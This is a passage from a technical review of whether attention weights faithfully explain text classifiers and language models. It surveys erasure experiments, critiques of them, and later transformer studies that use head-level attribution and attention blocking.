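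Large effects also don't guarantee a good ranking. Nobody in this exchange compared rankings on paired texts by erasing items in ranked order, so a gradient ranking might beat attention there too. The correlations that Jain and Wallace reported give little reason to expect attention to do better on paired texts. With recurrent encoders, attention's average τ with gradients was between 0.36 and 0.42 on language inference and between 0.17 and 0.30 on the question-answering tasks, which is no higher than on most of the single-text tasks.

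### Redundant evidence

Serrano and Smith already suspected that redundant sentences kept many decisions from flipping. Suppose a document has two sentences that each score 3 for class A and 0 for class B, with weights of 0.45 each, and a third that scores 0 for A and 2 for B, with a weight of 0.1. The model chooses A. Erasing any one sentence doesn't change the decision, even though either of the first two is enough to produce it alone.

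Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why tests disagree in such cases. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but explanations can make different kinds of claims. Highlighted words can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they suffice for it. They proved that standard measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Erasing items tests whether the decision depends on them. To test sufficiency, Serrano and Smith would have had to keep only the most attended items and see whether the decision stayed the same.

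Redundancy is a much weaker defence of attention against the comparison of rankings than against the single-weight results. In the example, erasing in order of attention flips the decision after two removals, the fewest possible with any order. Redundancy increases the number of removals that every ranking needs, so it does not by itself explain why the gradient ranking so often needed fewer than attention on the same document.

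### Evidence for and against the chosen class

Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight can mark either support for the predicted class or strong evidence for another one. Vashishth and colleagues give the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which "great", "too" and "bad" received the highest weights. In a test that erases items until the decision flips, a high weight on "bad" in a positive review counts against attention, while the gradient ranking can rank such words last. Serrano and Smith recognised that tying importance to the top class was a limitation, and that one could instead test whether high weights identify the items that push hardest towards any class. They left that test for later because it requires a way to compare an item's importance across several classes without relying on decision flips.

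Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they can't be negative. They removed the highest-ranked word and checked whether the model became less confident in its predicted class, as a positive weight implies. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a word, including Serrano and Smith's method of setting its attention weight to zero. Confidence rose in 31% of cases on Yelp and 28% on AG News. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, the sign was wrong in only 2% and 3% of cases.

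They then separated the gradient's sign from its size. Multiplying attention by the sign alone keeps the same word on top and only corrects the predicted direction, which reduced failures to 16% on Yelp and 18% on AG News. Multiplying by the size alone keeps every score positive but can put a different word first, and it reduced failures to 15% and 7%. The missing sign is therefore only part of the problem, since an unsigned correction helped at least as much. Jain and Wallace's measures were also unsigned, and attention over a recurrent encoder still agreed with them only weakly.

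We don't know how much of the gradient ranking's lead in the erasure tests came from its sign. Ranking by the gradient's absolute size would have been a fairer test of attention as a measure of influence in general. But most people who read a heatmap want to know why the model chose this class. For them, attention's lack of a sign is a defect in the explanation, so it is right that the test counts against attention for it.

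### States outside the training data

The classifiers were never trained on documents with erased attention weights. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this is a problem because a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends partly on its random starting weights and its designer's choices. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. The paper rejects a common version of the complaint, that one cannot tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. It argues that for one trained model the cause is unambiguous, since the experimenter removed something and the output changed.

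Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this concern a requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They define an explanation as faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions on the model and training has prepared the model for those interventions. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models to satisfy such conditions, and few ordinary models would meet them. Serrano and Smith's classifiers fail the second condition, so under this definition the erasure test could not show that any ranking is faithful, including the gradient ranking.

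The damage is greater for some erasure results than for others. Removing one small weight and rescaling the rest keeps the model close to the conditions it was trained in, but late removals take it much further from them. A word with a weight of 0.001 contributes only a thousandth of its own score to the document's, so training on that document does little to make the word's score sensible. Words like this decide the outcome once the experimenter has erased the large weights, which makes the very late flips in the recurrent FLANs the least secure of the findings. Still, if the leftover scores were mostly arbitrary, they would probably favour another of the five or ten classes fairly soon, and the decisions usually held.

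The finding that gradient-based rankings outperformed attention rankings is better supported. Gradient-based rankings generally flipped decisions after fewer removals than attention rankings did, and often after erasing less total attention, so the model tended to be closer to its normal states when its decision flipped.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on extra copies of its inputs with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. A classifier could be exposed to erased attention weights during training in the same way. But that would produce a different model, and a good result for its attention would not show that heatmaps explain the decisions of models trained in the ordinary way.

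### What survives

The strongest evidence against attention as an explanation comes from the comparison between rankings. In recurrent and convolutional classifiers that read a single text, the order of the attention weights is often a poor guide to which vectors the decision depends on, and gradients are usually a better one. None of the replies fully explains this result, although an unknown part of it is due to attention weights having no sign. The finding that most decisions stay the same when the item with the most attention is removed is equally well supported, but it is weak evidence against attention because other items can carry the same information.

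The claim that attention is not explanation is too broad as stated. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, an explanation is faithful or unfaithful with respect to a particular claim, and the erasure tests examined whether a higher attention weight means greater importance to the chosen class. They leave open whether the most attended items would be enough to produce the decision, and whether attention ranks items well in tasks where the model needs it.

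## Do the findings hold for transformers and large language models?

Serrano and Smith didn't test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and their result may not apply to them because transformers use attention differently. In newer experiments, attention weights averaged over a whole model or taken from its last layer are often a poor guide to what influenced the output, though weights from well-chosen parts of the model can be a good guide.

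### What changes in a transformer

Each of the 2019 classifiers ended in one attention layer that produced one vector, and the decision depended only on that vector. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each, and updates every vector in every layer. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a separate set of weights for every position in the text. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 sets of weights for the last position alone. To get a single importance ranking, a researcher has to choose one head or decide how to combine them.

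Erasing a weight in one head also removes less than it did in 2019. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, as a sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

Here $E$ is the position's starting vector, $A_i$ is what the attention heads in layer *i* add, and $M_i$ is what that layer's feed-forward network adds, computed from that position's vector alone. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, so if layer 5 has already copied information about a word to the last position, erasing that word's attention weight in layer 20 doesn't remove the information.

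Information can also travel in several steps. In prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", Zhou and colleagues found that early layers move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Heads in the middle layers then carry a representation of the whole phrase to the last position. A heatmap of those middle layers could highlight "amphibian" without showing that its vector now includes "not". Recurrent encoders caused the same problem in the 2019 tests, but in a transformer the attention heads themselves mix information between positions.

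Much of the last token's attention goes to positions that add no new information. In six language models, the last token put between 64% and 80% of its attention, on average, on itself and on the first token, which only marks the start of the text. This marker could easily rank first by weight. Erasing it with Serrano and Smith's method would also distort the other weights. If the marker had a weight of 0.75, rescaling would multiply all the others by four.

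### From erased weights to deleted words

The erasure test first became a standard way to score explanations of text classifiers. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed words in order of importance and measured the average fraction removed before the classifier's decision changed. They also counted how often removing the top word alone changed it. But they deleted words from the text instead of erasing attention weights, because they took an importance score to describe the word itself.

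This is closer to what readers of heatmaps want to know, but a poor result could now mean either that the attention layer misranked its items or that the encoder had spread the evidence across them.

The experiments covered five datasets, two attention formulas and five encoders. Two encoders were recurrent (LSTM and GRU), one was convolutional (CNN), one processed each word without context (MLP), and the fifth was BERT, a transformer. Chrysostomou and Aletras put a single attention layer on top of BERT and ranked words by that layer's weights, so they did not test BERT's own attention heads. The table shows the average fraction of words they had to delete, where a lower figure means a better ranking. The last two columns are for models with their proposed remedy, which gives each word a separate score.

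| Encoder | Attention ranking | Product ranking | Attention ranking, with word score | Product ranking, with word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Without the word score, the product ranking beat the attention ranking for every encoder, and both did best with the context-free network, much as in 2019. But Serrano and Smith found that attention did about as well as the gradient ranking when they removed the encoder, whereas here the gradient ranking needed only 0.21 of the words with the context-free network and attention needed 0.41. The switch from erasing weights to deleting words can't explain this difference, because deleting a word from a context-free model has exactly the same effect as erasing its weight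 and rescaling the rest. The different datasets may explain it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras blamed contextualisation for attention's poor results, so they added a number that ignores context. In the simplest version, the model learns one multiplier for each word in its vocabulary, applies it to the word's vector from the lookup table and adds up the entries to get a score $s_i$. The document vector becomes

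$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

Accuracy stayed roughly the same, and the product ranking improved for every encoder. On hospital records averaging 2,180 words, flipping a decision took about 44 deletions instead of 220.

The attention ranking gained much less, and it became slightly worse for the two encoders that were neither recurrent nor transformers. With every encoder except BERT, deleting the most attended word also flipped fewer decisions than before. This may be because an item's influence now depends on its attention weight multiplied by its word score, while a heatmap of attention weights shows only the weight. The gradient with respect to the weight reflects the word score. The remedy therefore makes a better explanation available, but not through the attention heatmap.

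Serrano and Smith erased attention weights and did not delete input words, but some later papers describe the 2019 experiment as if it had deleted words. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that "removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures". Serrano and Smith reported no such failures from erasing low weights. Kadem and Zheng also credit them with finding a weak correlation between attention and gradients, which was Jain and Wallace's result.

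### How reliable is the flip score?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested whether six faithfulness scores favour real explanations over random ones. They built thousands of pairs, each with one explanation from an established method and one that gave every word a random importance. With BERT, the fraction of words deleted before the prediction flipped favoured the real explanation in 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, did so in 77%. It also needed only five model runs per explanation, compared with an average of 39 for the flip score.

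When the score was based on deleting only the top word, the real explanation scored higher than the random one in just 8% of pairs. Most pairs were tied because deleting one word rarely flips a decision, so the low figure doesn't mean that random explanations scored better.

Flips are a coarse measure because they show only whether the top class changed. In a task with two classes, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Flips also depend on the model's default class, which it assigns to an empty text. If the model already assigns a document to that class, deleting words may never flip the decision, however good the ranking is. Chan and colleagues gave such a document the worst possible score of 1, whereas Serrano and Smith excluded it.

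A default class could explain some odd figures in Chrysostomou and Aletras's results for tweets about drug side effects. With the LSTM encoder, three methods that don't use attention all required deleting between 80% and 88% of the words to change the model's decision. Because such different methods did almost equally badly, the cause is more likely to be the model than the way they ranked the words.

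These problems make the fractions hard to interpret, but they affect comparisons between rankings less. The default class is the same for every ranking of a document, and averaging over thousands of documents can reveal a difference that would be unreliable in a single document. Chan and colleagues' check is also limited, because it left out attention and assumed that the established methods were more faithful than random scores.

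### Predicting what happens when text is removed

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked whether attention weights in language models with up to 8 billion parameters predict how much the output depends on each part of the input, which is close to the 2019 question. To remove part of the text, they blocked every head in every layer from giving it any weight, then measured how much less probable the model's original response became. This also stops other tokens from picking up the blocked text's information, so in practice it is close to deleting the text, whereas the 2019 erasure isolated a single attention layer.

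Averaging the weights over all heads gave poor results for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances that the model mentioned in its answer, but the average counted this head equally with heads in layers 6 and 25 that gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

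The researchers therefore learned a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head *h* in each layer *l*, and scored a piece of text *s* by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. They fitted the coefficients to the effects of real removals, using 2,000 examples and 32 random removals for each. On new examples, they checked how far the response's probability fell after removing the five top-scoring pieces, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals.

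The learned scores consistently beat both average attention and a gradient method. They did about as well as a method that needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every new example. So the weights contain information about importance, but extracting it took training on the effects of real removals. This doesn't make an ordinary attention heatmap faithful. It also doesn't reverse the 2019 comparison with gradients, because the gradient method here was different. It summed the absolute gradients with respect to the token vectors, so it couldn't separate evidence for the response from evidence against it.

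*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. It describes a predictor that uses each head's average attention to estimate the effect of removing an image region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads supplies 1,152 such averages. The training examples include only questions that the model answered correctly, so the predictor may work less well for wrong answers, which people often most want explained.

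An experiment on detecting fake speech comes closer to Serrano and Smith's single-weight test. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector whose attention layer weighs 13 vectors, each from a different layer of a speech encoder. Won set one vector at a time to zero within the attention layer and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing vectors with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (rank correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a link in either direction.

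The detector's classifier also receives a plain average of the 13 vectors, so information can bypass the attention layer. When Won cut off the attention branch completely, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The weights tracked importance only where the attention branch was helping. The test is small, with 13 items in one model, but it supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's advice to check first whether a task needs attention. The attention pattern hardly changed when Won resampled the recordings, so a stable heatmap can still be unfaithful.

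### Finding the passage that a model used

When text is removed, a model may be responding to the unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of the text. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoided this problem by scoring explanations on cases where they knew which text the model had used. They gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, it must have taken the answer from the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word.

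This tests much the same claim as the 2019 paper, that high attention marks what produced the output, but with a different method. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- attention from the most influential head in the last layer
- attention from the head, in any layer, that did most to favour the model's answer over a competing one
- integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one
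- ablation, which replaces one token at a time and measures the effect on the answer

Each explanation's score was the reciprocal of the answer word's rank, so a rank of 1 scored 1 and a rank of 10 scored 0.1. With one contradicting passage, the head chosen from any layer had a median score of 0.345, compared with 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for ablation. Last-layer attention came last, with a mean of 0.147. With two contradicting passages, the chosen head had a mean of 0.526 and last-layer attention 0.162.

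Both attention methods select a head, so the large gap between them shows how much the choice of layer matters. By the last layer, heads in earlier layers may have copied the answer to the position where the model uses it. But the better method requires the competing answers in advance and picks a head separately for each question. Its success shows that some head usually points to the right word, which is less useful to someone who doesn't know the competing answers.

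Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could be used to tell if a model had used the passage or its own knowledge, and the methods ranked differently. With a contradicting passage, ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty and the chosen head about 17%, while integrated gradients and last-layer attention removed only about 9%. Integrated gradients were thus good at locating an answer in the passage but poor at showing whether the model had relied on it. All four methods did worse on long passages. When the model was given two passages, the attention methods tended to favour the first, while ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, whichever one the model had used.

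### Experiments that share only the method

Other researchers block or change attention to find out what a part of the model does, without asking whether larger weights mean greater importance. Zhou and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, from a chosen layer onwards. They tested this on Llama-3.1 with 648 prompts. The model often got prompts wrong when they contained a negation. For example, it might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Blocking attention in the later layers raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The higher figure is the best result across all starting layers, so it probably overstates the gain on new prompts.

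In a second experiment, they blocked a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they blocked layers around the 14th but rose when they blocked layers around the 17th. Attention clearly affects the answer here, but it can help in one layer and do harm a few layers later, which an average over layers would hide. The experiment doesn't rank the words of the prompt, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2019 result. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, also block individual attention links in models that solve grid puzzles, and treat the results as exploratory.

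Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added attention instead of removing it. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head of several small language models. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% at a distance of five tokens, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. Their evidence is limited because the increases were small in absolute terms. The average weight in the Llama model rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and a change that small might make little difference even if attention weights were a perfect guide to importance.
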